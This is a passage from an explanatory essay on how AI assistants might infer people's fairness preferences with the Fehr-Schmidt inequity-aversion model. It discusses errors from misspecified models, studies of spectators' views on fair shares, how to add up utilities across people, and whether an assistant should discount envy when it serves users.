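The assistant that ignores reciprocity would never ask, because it is almost certain that α is above 0.25 and so expects practically no gain from an answer. Its mistake about why people reject offers therefore both leads it to the wrong deal and keeps it from checking.

Averaging utilities over the posterior can also let an unlikely but large α determine the choice. Suppose the user's α is zero with a probability of 90 percent and 4 with a probability of 10 percent. With an α of 4, (12, 20) has a utility of −20, so its expected utility is 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 20 = 8.8. The assistant would choose (10, 10), which has a utility of 10 for either α, although there is a 90 percent chance that the user prefers (12, 20).

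Measuring the loss in dollars instead of utility changes the answer. For a user with an α of 4, the second deal is worth 30 units of utility less than the first. But an extra $6 would make up for it, because each dollar the user gains also narrows the gap by a dollar, and (18, 20) has a utility of 10, the same as the first deal. In dollars of equivalent value to the user, the second deal has an expected gain of 0.9 × $2 = $1.80 and an expected loss of 0.1 × $6 = $0.60, so the assistant should take it. Choices can reveal how each possible user would rank the deals, but not how to weigh one possible user's loss against another's gain, so the designer has to choose a unit. The designer should also check whether rare, very high values of α determine the assistant's decisions.

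### How errors in the model affect the estimate

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how far a wrong model of behaviour can distort what an observer infers about a person's goals. They used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence to measure the difference between the person's true choice probabilities and those the model predicts for someone with the same goals. The KL divergence is the average, over the choices the person makes, of the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the predicted one. It is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are the same.

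Hong and colleagues' worst-case result applies when people choose from a continuous range of actions. For any assumed model and any set of observed choices, they construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose inferred goals are badly wrong. This person is much more likely than the model predicts to choose actions within tiny intervals around the observed ones. The intervals are so narrow that the KL divergence stays close to zero, but the estimate depends on the probabilities at the observed actions. According to the theorem, the squared error is more than half the largest possible squared distance between two parameter values. That bound can't hold when the estimate is in the middle of the range, where the error can be at most a quarter of that squared distance, but even a quarter would be a very large error.

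Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely to exist. The construction also doesn't work for a menu with two options, because neither option is a tiny part of the range, so a large change in the probability of either one shows up in the KL divergence. The construction is more relevant to tasks in which people divide money with a slider.

Their positive result limits the error under stronger conditions. If θ* is the true parameter value and θ̃ is the estimate, then

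E[(θ̃ − θ*)²] ≤ (2/c) × E[KL divergence at θ*]

where c is the minimum curvature of the log-probability of the choices as θ changes. With unlimited data, the reasoning is short. The estimate is the value that makes the average KL divergence smallest. Moving from there to the true value raises the divergence by at least c/2 times the squared distance, so if the divergence at the true value is small, the distance must be small too. The result also requires that the correct model would identify the true value from the data, so it leaves out ordinary sampling error.

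In the logit version of the Fehr-Schmidt model, the curvature from one question is the quantity used earlier to measure information, (g/τ)² × P × (1 − P). With a gap of 8 and τ = 1, this is 16 if the person is indifferent and 0.63 if they choose one option 99 percent of the time. A KL divergence of 0.02 limits the error in α to 0.05 if c is 16, but only to 0.25 if c is 0.63. So questions near a person's tipping point also limit the error in the estimate caused by a slightly wrong model. A question about α alone provides no information about β, so it fails the condition as stated, which requires every question to provide information about every parameter. The argument needs the condition to hold only on average across the questions.

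The assistant could not have used this bound to detect the problem. With τ = 1, someone whose true α is 0.125 but who acts as though it were 0.75 rejects an offer of $4 out of $20 more than 99 percent of the time. The model without reciprocity predicts 8 percent at the true α, so the KL divergence there is about 2.5, which is large. But the assistant can't calculate this divergence without knowing the true α. It can only see that the model with α = 0.75 fits the rejections perfectly.

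Hong and colleagues also ran experiments, mostly with simulated people who misjudged risks, cared too little about the future or were still learning the task. One experiment used recordings of ten real people steering a spacecraft in a video game to infer where they were trying to land. The inferred location was more accurate when the assumed model matched their steering more closely. This is encouraging, but each experiment had only one unknown number, the people's errors were mistakes in pursuing a goal, and no experiment tested whether one motive could be mistaken for another.

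### Mistakes about the available options

An observer can also be wrong about what the person could have chosen. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studied this with simulated people demonstrating routes through a grid. A simulated robot updated its beliefs in the way described above, but sometimes assumed the wrong set of alternatives.

Suppose a form lets a user divide a bonus in only two ways: $14 for themselves and $2 for a colleague, or $12 and $4. They choose the second. Under the formula, this choice implies a β above 0.5. If the assistant wrongly believes that the alternative was $10 each, it will conclude that β is below 0.25. With τ = 1, the choice favours a β of 0.6 over one of 0.1 by a factor of 3.6 given the true options, but it favours 0.1 over 0.6 by a factor of 13 given the options the assistant imagines.

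This has the same structure as the worst cases that Freedman and colleagues found. The observer wrongly believes that the best option was available, and the person's choice is worse than everything else the observer believes was available, so the observer updates in the opposite direction from the truth. They measured the harm as the reward lost compared with a robot that knew the real options. The average loss was 2.06 when the robot's assumed set overlapped with the real one and only the assumed set contained the best option, but 0.23 when the assumed set contained all the real options as well as the best one.

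They therefore suggest that it may be safer to assume too many options than too few. An assistant that considered all three divisions of the bonus would still wrongly favour a β of 0.1, but by a factor of only 2.9, so it would be much less confident. Assuming too many options can also cause harm. In another test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal. The robot assumed they had also rejected routes that avoided danger by never reaching the goal, and its loss was 0.67.

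Freedman and colleagues proved that mistaking one set of options for another causes zero expected loss if the person would make the same choice from either set and each set is equally likely to be the real one or the one the system assumes. This helps a designer only if errors are symmetric. They probably aren't when an app records what people chose but not what it showed them. Recording the options shown each time someone chooses avoids the problem.

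The more recent *General Social Agents* deals with model error by testing predictions on a random sample of situations. It drew 1,500 games at random from a family of 883,320 strategic games and had 4,500 people play them. On average, language-model agents tuned on an older game assigned 1.54 times as much probability to the actions people took as untuned agents did. Because the games were sampled at random, this result applies to average performance across the family, even if the theory behind the agents is wrong. It gives no guarantee for any particular game or for games outside the family.

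The same method could work for one user. A designer could list the kinds of division that an assistant will face, draw 40 at random and ask the user to choose in each. If the fitted model predicts 34 of the choices correctly, its accuracy across the list is probably between 71 and 93 percent. This test would have exposed the assistant's mistake about reciprocity if the list had included enough deals like (12, 20).

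### Learning agents and gaps that change over time

Hughes and colleagues gave learning agents Fehr-Schmidt rewards in 2018, and their results show that the effects of α and β depend heavily on the situation. Groups of five agents collected apples in two games. In the first, apples grew only if someone cleaned a polluted water supply. Agents that disliked being ahead (β) learned to clean it, while a dislike of being behind (α) did not help. In the second, the apples ran out if agents picked them too quickly. There, a dislike of being behind helped much more, because agents with this dislike fined the ones that took too much. Even one such agent could get the others to restrain their picking, but the fines destroyed much of the group's earnings. No single pair of values is therefore best in every situation, even for a designer who only wants cooperation.

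Hughes and colleagues also had to decide when a gap exists, since agents earn their rewards at different moments. They compared running totals that fade with time:

eₜ = γλ eₜ₋₁ + rₜ

Here rₜ is the agent's latest reward, eₜ is its running total, and γλ is a number below one that sets how quickly old rewards fade. At γλ = 0.9, a reward from ten steps ago counts about a third as much as a new one.

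An assistant that makes many decisions for the same user has to determine whether the user compares payoffs day by day or in total. Suppose the user is $5 ahead of a colleague on Monday and $5 behind on Tuesday. With α = 0.8 and β = 0.5, comparing each day's payoffs subtracts 2.5 from the user's utility on Monday and 4 on Tuesday. Comparing their totals on Tuesday evening subtracts nothing. One-off laboratory choices can't show which comparison the user cares about, so the assistant would need to observe or ask about sequences of choices.

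Learning values from demonstrations raises the same difficulty. The framework of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues scores a course of action by adding up the scores of its steps. If each step is a day and its score depends only on that day's payoffs, this amounts to comparing payoffs day by day. A designer who wants to compare totals has to include them in the description of each situation.

Their framework also gives each value a weight of zero or more, so it cannot represent people who would rather see a value undermined. If one of the values is "not being behind", this rules out a negative α. The designer could allow for one by including the other person's payoff as a separate value. Someone with an α of −0.2 would then put a weight of 0.8 on their own payoff and 0.2 on the other person's when they are behind. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested their method on simulated firefighting and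 route choices, so it still needs testing with real people, whose motives nobody knows in advance.

### Language models tuned to human choices

*General Social Agents* ran its fairness agents on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, with instructions that described each agent's traits using numbers from 1 to 10. It searched 20 sets of three agents for the set whose choices best matched Charness and Rabin's results in six dictator games. The table shows the average difference between the share of agents and the share of people choosing an option.

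| Games | Untuned | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Six dictator games used for tuning | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Twenty two-stage games, first player | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| Twenty two-stage games, second player | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Eight new three-player games | 0.259 | 0.206 |

The three-player games are the hardest test because both the games and their 494 participants were new. The improvement there was much smaller, about a fifth. Agents tuned on irrelevant traits, such as a passion for taxidermy, did no better than untuned ones, so the fairness traits seem to matter.

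The numbers in the instructions are not estimates of α and β, though. One of the three agents was given a 10 for self-interest and a 10 for inequity aversion, but those scores don't determine how much of its own money it would give up to reduce a payoff gap. To estimate that, a researcher would have to fit the formula to the agent's choices, as with a human participant.

### A language model's own α and β

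The same method can measure the preferences of an untuned model. The study gives choice shares for GPT-4o instead of fitted parameters, but its choices still limit what the parameters could be. In the dictator game that the study uses as an example, the dictator can have 600 while the other person gets 400, or 300 while the other gets 700. Under the formula, choosing the second option requires

β − 2α > 1.5

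Fehr and Schmidt's restrictions rule this out. Someone who values both people's money equally has α = −0.5 and β = 0.5 and is indifferent between the two options. Choosing the second option therefore means valuing the other person's money more than one's own. GPT-4o strongly favoured the second option in nearly all six games. If it did so in this one, its fitted parameters would be those of an extreme altruist.

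There are two reasons to doubt that description. In the three-player games, GPT-4o again usually chose the option labelled second, so it may have a habit of choosing second options. Swapping the labels and the order would test this. The model also gives up nothing by being generous, because it has no use for the money. Its α and β may therefore describe a norm for how a dictator ought to answer, or how people in its training data talk about sharing. Newer models may also answer quite differently.

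A model whose α and β exactly match the human averages has not necessarily learned what any particular person wants. Suppose half of a population always shares equally and the other half never does. A model that shares equally half the time matches the population's overall rate but predicts each person's choice correctly only half the time. An observer who had seen one earlier choice by each person would be right every time. *General Social Agents* compares only the proportions of a group that make each choice, so its comparisons can't distinguish that observer from the model.

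A better test would give the model some of one person's choices and have it predict the rest. The researcher would then give the model a different person's choices but still have it predict the first person's remaining choices. If the predictions are just as good, the model has learned about people in general and nothing about the first person.

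## Which fairness preferences an AI should serve

Suppose a manager asks an assistant to divide a bonus between two employees. The manager's α and β concern only the manager's own position, not how the employees should fare relative to each other. The economist John Harsanyi distinguished between personal and moral preferences. Personal preferences guide most of what people do, and can include envy and affection. Moral preferences are what people want when they disregard their own position, for instance by imagining an equal chance of being anyone affected. A fitted Fehr-Schmidt model describes personal preferences, but the assistant needs the manager's moral preferences to divide the bonus.

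### Judgements about other people's shares

In a spectator experiment, a participant decides how two other people share some money and has no stake in the result. The Fehr-Schmidt formula leaves out the gap between those two people, so a spectator who is richer than both should not care how they share a fixed sum. If redistribution destroys some of the money, the spectator's lead over them grows, and a spectator with a positive β objects to that. The formula therefore predicts that such a spectator will respond to the cost of redistribution but not to how the inequality arose.

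Real spectators do nearly the opposite. The largest study, *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025), covers more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the economy*, spectators decided how two workers would share a $6 bonus, and the versions differed in whether luck or merit had created the inequality and whether redistributing the money was costly. The source of the inequality had a substantially larger effect than the cost on how much inequality people accepted. In Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden's comparison of Americans and Norwegians, people in both countries accepted much more inequality when it came from merit instead of luck, while a cost of redistribution had a negligible effect.

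Two recent British studies asked about inequality in life satisfaction, which people report on a scale from 0 to 10. Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025), in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, surveyed 300 adults in April 2025. Respondents chose between guaranteed outcomes and gambles, first as medical decisions about their own lives and then as policies for a whole population. One question offered a life situation that people typically rated 6, or a gamble between one rated 8 and one rated 4. For their own lives, the typical respondent refused the gamble when the chance of the worse outcome was 1 in 2 and accepted it when the chance was 1 in 5. For the population, where that chance was the share of people who would end up worse off, the typical respondent refused at 1 in 5 and accepted at 1 in 10.

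The policy would affect respondents too, though they didn't know how, so anyone thinking only of their own prospects should have answered both versions the same way. When gambles involving death are left out, 87 percent of respondents were averse to inequality in society and 79 percent to personal risk. According to the paper's text, 73 percent were more averse to inequality than to risk, but the figure in its table includes people equally averse to both. Part of the difference may also come from the change from a medical decision to a government one.

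Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, asked 2,068 adults a more direct question in August 2025: if helping someone rise from 2 to 3 on the scale is worth 100, how much is a one-point rise from each higher level worth? The median answer was 83 for a rise from 3 to 4 and 49 for a rise from 9 to 10. These answers fit well with a simple rule in which the value of one more point to a person at level U is proportional to U^−ε, with ε = 0.48. Layard and Oparina call this exponent α, but it is unrelated to being behind others.

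These numbers depend on the method, as estimates of α do. Layard and Oparina compared their results with those of Cooper and colleagues. If raising someone from 2 to 4 is worth 100, raising someone from 8 to 10 is worth more than 50 in the direct survey, but only between about 2 and 13 in the gambles. In the direct survey, about a fifth of respondents said the questions made no sense at all, and their ε was −0.10, compared with 0.61 among people who said the questions made complete sense. The answers also may not be fully impartial, since ε was around 0.5 among people who rated their own lives 7 or lower and 0.14 among those who rated them 10.

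### Fair shares that are not equal shares

The Fehr-Schmidt model measures unfairness relative to an equal split. That is a natural starting point when the money comes from an experimenter, but less so when people have earned it. In *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals*, Cappelen, Hole and colleagues had 96 students at a Norwegian business school produce the money before dividing it. Each student received 300 kroner, about $50, and could invest up to 200 in each of two games. A random draw determined whether their investments doubled or quadrupled. In each game, the student then proposed how to divide the joint income with a partner.

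Cappelen and colleagues considered three ideals. Strict egalitarians want to divide the income equally. Libertarians want each person to keep what they produced. Liberal egalitarians hold people responsible for how much they invested but not for the rate they happened to draw, so they divide the income in proportion to investment. Liberal egalitarianism is the closest of the three to a merit-based ideal. The table shows what each ideal would give the student who proposes the division.

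| Proposer's investment | Partner's investment | Joint income | Egalitarian | Merit-based | Libertarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200, doubled | 100, doubled | 600 | 300 | 400 | 400 |
| 200, quadrupled | 200, doubled | 1,200 | 600 | 600 | 800 |
| 200, doubled | 100, quadrupled | 800 | 400 | 533 | 400 |

Students also cared about their own money. In the model, a student who keeps y out of a joint income X has utility

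U = g y − w (y − m)² / (2X)

where m is the share that their ideal gives them, g is the weight on money and w is the weight on fairness. The best proposal is to keep m + (g/w)X, or everything if that is more than X. A student who keeps 400 in the first situation could be a merit-based chooser who cares only about fairness, or an egalitarian with g/w = 1/6. In the second situation the first of these students would keep 600 and the other 800.

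An estimated 43.5 percent of the students were strict egalitarians, 38.1 percent liberal egalitarians and 18.4 percent libertarians. With so few students, the first figure has a margin of error of about plus or minus 18 points. Still, dropping any of the three ideals made the model fit much worse. Students asked for 73 percent of the income on average when the investments or rates differed and 71 percent when both were the same, so there was little sign that they picked whichever ideal paid them most. But Cappelen and colleagues could not tell which student held which ideal, because each student made only two proposals and 75 of the 96 proposals offered less than any of the ideals required.

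To see what happens when an observer assumes the wrong ideal, it helps to rewrite the Fehr-Schmidt utility with a fair share m in place of the equal split:

U = x − 2α max(m − x, 0) − 2β max(x − m, 0)

When m is half the total, this is the original formula, because being $1 above an equal share means being $2 ahead. For example, a merit-based chooser with β = 0.6 might choose between $10 for themselves with $2 for another person, and $7 each. If luck determined who would be ahead, the unequal option is worth 10 − 0.6 × 8 = 5.2 to them, so they choose $7 each. If they did five sixths of the work, $10 out of $12 is their fair share, so the unequal option is worth the full 10 and they would choose it even over $9 each.

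An observer who used the original formula and saw only the choices about earned money would infer that this person's β is below 0.125, while one who saw only the choices about luck would infer that it is above 0.375. If half of the choices were of each kind, the person would pick the equal split half the time, whether it paid $7 or $9. Their own payoff would seem to have little effect on their choices, so the fitted noise scale τ would be enormous, and the observer would describe someone with a clear and stable principle as erratic.

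A sample of 96 business students can't show how common each ideal is in other populations. In the 60-country study, Almås and colleagues found that the merit-based view was the most common one in the Western world, but that the egalitarian and libertarian views had substantial support in many countries. People disagreed mostly about whether inequality caused by luck is fair. In *Just Cheap Talk?*, Hufe and Weishaar (2025) found that most respondents held intermediate positions rather than strictly egalitarian or libertarian ones.

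"Merit" can also mean something other than contribution. *Fairness in Winner-Take-All Competitions*, a summary from the Norwegian School of Economics (NHH), describes experiments with more than 7,000 Americans. About a third of spectators gave none of the winner's money to the runner-up, and winners kept about two thirds of the money on average. People accepted more inequality when performance had decided the winner than when luck had, even if the winner was ahead by the smallest possible margin. In that case, paying people in proportion to performance would have meant a nearly equal split.

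A person's view of a particular inequality also depends on what they think caused it. Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2022) argue in *Attitudes to inequality* that understanding these attitudes requires knowing both people's fairness preferences and their beliefs about the sources of inequality. In the bonus example, the manager may favour one employee because they think that employee did most of the work. If the records show otherwise, the assistant should tell the manager about the records and leave the manager's ideal unchanged. A β fitted to the manager's past decisions would reflect both that ideal and the mistaken belief about who did the work.

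### Adding people's utilities together

When a decision affects several people, an assistant might estimate each person's Fehr-Schmidt utility and choose whatever gives the largest sum. Suppose two people have the same α and β, and one has x while the other has a smaller amount y. Their utilities add up to

x − β(x − y) + y − α(x − y) = x + y − (α + β)(x − y)

Giving the better-off person one more dollar changes this sum by 1 − (α + β). If α + β is more than 1, the sum falls even though one person is richer and the other has lost no money. The threshold is the same in a larger group if the person who gains is already the richest, because the formula divides each gap by the number of other people.

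The table applies this to the means from Blanco and colleagues' experiment and from Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis.

| Source of the means | α | β | α + β | Effect of $1 more for the better-off person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanco and colleagues | 1.18 | 0.47 | 1.65 | −0.65 |
| Meta-analysis, all estimates | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.80 | +0.20 |
| Meta-analysis, strategic games | 0.83 | 0.23 | 1.06 | −0.06 |
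| Meta-analysis, individual choices | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.61 | +0.39 |

Suppose two people have $10 each, and one of them could get $12 at no cost to the other. With Blanco and colleagues' means, the sum of their utilities falls from 20 to 18.7, so the assistant would turn the money down. With the overall means from the meta-analysis, the sum rises to 20.4, so it would accept. The assistant's decision depends on which estimates its designers chose. Reciprocity probably inflates α in strategic games, so anger at unkind offers in those games could lead the assistant to refuse the money even though nobody here has been unkind.

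Adding utilities also assumes that one unit of utility counts the same for everyone. In the Fehr-Schmidt model, this means that a dollar is worth the same to each person as long as the gaps between them don't change. Choices can't test this assumption, since rescaling one person's utilities and noise together leaves their choices the same. If the better-off person's utility gets a weight of k and the other person's a weight of 1, the extra dollar changes the sum by

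k(1 − β) − α

This is positive when k is above about 2.2 with Blanco and colleagues' means, and when k is above 0.7 with the overall meta-analytic means. A designer who thinks money matters only half as much to the richer person (k = 0.5) would therefore block the raise under either set of means.

The studies of life satisfaction need a similar assumption. Layard and Oparina assume that a point on the scale means the same for everyone. They concede that this is "surely not perfect" but argue that without a good deal of comparability, life satisfaction would not correlate with people's circumstances as it does. Such correlations show that the scores contain shared information, but not that one person's step from 6 to 7 is the same size as another's. Cooper and colleagues rescale each person's utilities to have the same spread over the current British distribution of life satisfaction, which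 gives everyone's preferences equal voting power, however strongly they care.

How the researcher combines the answers also matters. Average life satisfaction in Britain is 7.45. Cooper and colleagues calculated the level that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual unequal distribution. Averaging people's utilities from the policy questions gave 6.53, and using the median utilities gave 5.69.

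An assistant could apply people's moral preferences to how each person fares instead of adding up self-centred utilities. Under Layard and Oparina's rule, a gain to anyone counts as an improvement as long as nobody else's life satisfaction falls, and a gain to someone worse off counts for more. The rule may treat gains as improvements partly because the survey's answers ran from "not at all important" to "very important", which left no way to say that a gain would do harm. Envy can still affect the result through the life satisfaction scores. If one employee's raise lowers a colleague's life satisfaction from 6 to 5, the rule counts that like any other loss.

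### Whether to leave out envy and spite

Harsanyi wanted to exclude such losses. In his 1977 essay *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behavior*, he argued that envy, malice, resentment and sadism should not count in social decisions. In his view, our obligation to satisfy other people's preferences comes from goodwill towards them, and goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help them hurt another.

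An example shows the force of this argument. Suppose an assistant that maximizes the sum of Fehr-Schmidt utilities has to give $12 to one person and $8 to another. Both have β = 0.5, but Anna has α = 4 and Ben has α = 0. If Anna gets the $12, her utility is 10 and Ben's is 8, for a total of 18. If Ben gets it, his utility is 10 and Anna's is −8, for a total of 2. The assistant gives Anna the larger share because she is envious, so anyone who understood the rule would have a reason to act envious too. With Anna's α set to zero, the total is 18 either way. Removing α also solves the blocked-raise problem, because an extra dollar for the better-off person then changes the sum by 1 − β, which is positive for any β below 1.

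But choices don't show how much of a person's behaviour is envy. As shown earlier, a chooser with α = 0.8 and β = 0.5 makes the same two-person choices as one who values both people's money equally and has α = 1.3 and β = 0. Suppose the assistant sets α to zero for both, then compares giving the chooser $10 and a stranger $2 with giving the chooser $2 and the stranger $10. The edited utilities are 6 and 2 for the first chooser but 6 and 6 for the second. A third chooser with the same behaviour has α = 0 and a negative weight on the stranger's money, so setting α to zero would not remove their ill will. An assistant that edits motives therefore has to assume which of the three choosers it is serving.

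A high α may not reflect malice either. Someone who rejects low offers may be objecting to the way the proposer treats them, and someone with a merit-based ideal may object to a lead that the other person didn't earn. A system for learning fairness preferences ought to keep both objections, because they are complaints about unfairness.

The objection to any editing of preferences is that it replaces people's values with the designers'. Deciding that a preference is envy rather than a legitimate grievance is a moral judgement, and in a widely used assistant that judgement would apply to millions of people who may never hear of it. Stanford's teaching materials *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* discuss this problem using the economist Amartya Sen's work on "nosy" preferences, which concern other people's affairs. The materials warn that an assistant enforcing community standards may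 be enforcing a dominant group's norms.

Leaving every preference in place is not neutral either. Stanford's central claim is that every technical choice in learning preferences is also a choice about whose preferences matter. Stanford would allow an assistant to override a preference that seriously harms other people, that formed under poor conditions such as fatigue, or that causes collective harm when many people act on it. The assistant should explain each override, document the harm and let people appeal.

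By these standards, the case for excluding envy is strongest when an assistant divides things among several people, because acting on one person's α directly reduces what another receives. It is weaker when an assistant acts for a single user, who bears part of the cost. A user who wants to turn down $12 because a rival would get $20 may be making a mistake, but the designer's dislike of envy is not a good enough reason to override the decision. In either case, an openly stated rule about which outcomes an assistant will not pursue is easier to defend than a hidden correction to people's motives.

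### Two numbers or a richer model

The main argument for keeping α and β is that one person provides very little data. A few dozen well-chosen questions can usefully constrain two parameters, while a flexible model fitted to so few answers must rely mostly on other people's choices. Small models can also describe choices well when their form suits the task. Gehrke and González Amador used only six allocations per parent to estimate how averse parents were to inequality between their children. The model's predictions for the allocations used to fit it were off by an average of 0.84 tokens out of nine, and their correlation with the actual allocations was 0.88.

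Cappelen and colleagues add that separating what people think is fair from how much money they will give up for it requires a parametric model. A system that only predicted proposals could be accurate without distinguishing a selfish egalitarian from a sincere believer in merit.

People can also inspect and correct a small model. An assistant can tell its user that it estimates they would give up 43 cents to make a richer person a dollar poorer. If the user objects, the assistant can lower α and show which decisions would change. A designer who excludes envy from group decisions can publish that rule in one line, and an auditor can check it. Nobody can yet inspect or correct preferences as easily when they are spread across the weights of a neural network.

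These advantages are smaller if the numbers describe the wrong thing. A user who agrees with the 43 cents may be thinking of a colleague who cheated them. β measures how people respond to the cost of equality, but the spectator studies show that the source of the inequality matters more. The formula doesn't include that source, so correcting α and β can't account for it. The model also predicts the same people's choices in other games poorly, which is another reason to want more than two numbers.

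A richer model can still be small, since the formula with a fair share m adds only the person's ideal to α and β. The first and third situations in the table of investments are enough to distinguish the three ideals if the user answers as a spectator, with none of their own money involved. In both situations, an egalitarian would divide the income equally, and a merit-based chooser would give two thirds to the person who invested more. In the first situation, a libertarian would also give that person two thirds, but in the third would divide the income equally. For intermediate positions, m could be a weighted average of the shares that the three ideals prescribe.

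Cappelen and colleagues were wary of questions without personal stakes, because people can answer them without showing any willingness to act on the ideal they endorse. Hufe and Weishaar found that high stakes didn't significantly change the fairness preferences they measured, which offers some reassurance. The assistant could therefore learn m from a few hypothetical cases and use choices with real money to estimate how much the user would give up for it.

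This model works when an assistant can observe what each person contributed. It doesn't define m for a family deciding who should care for a parent, or for a team in which one member is ill and another was promised a promotion. Need, promises and past favours all affect what people think is fair in such cases, but the model would soon lose the advantage of being small if it had a parameter for each. A language model could take these considerations into account from the user's description, but it would be harder to check. For a decision that matters, the assistant should show the user its proposed division and the reason for it, and let the user change either.
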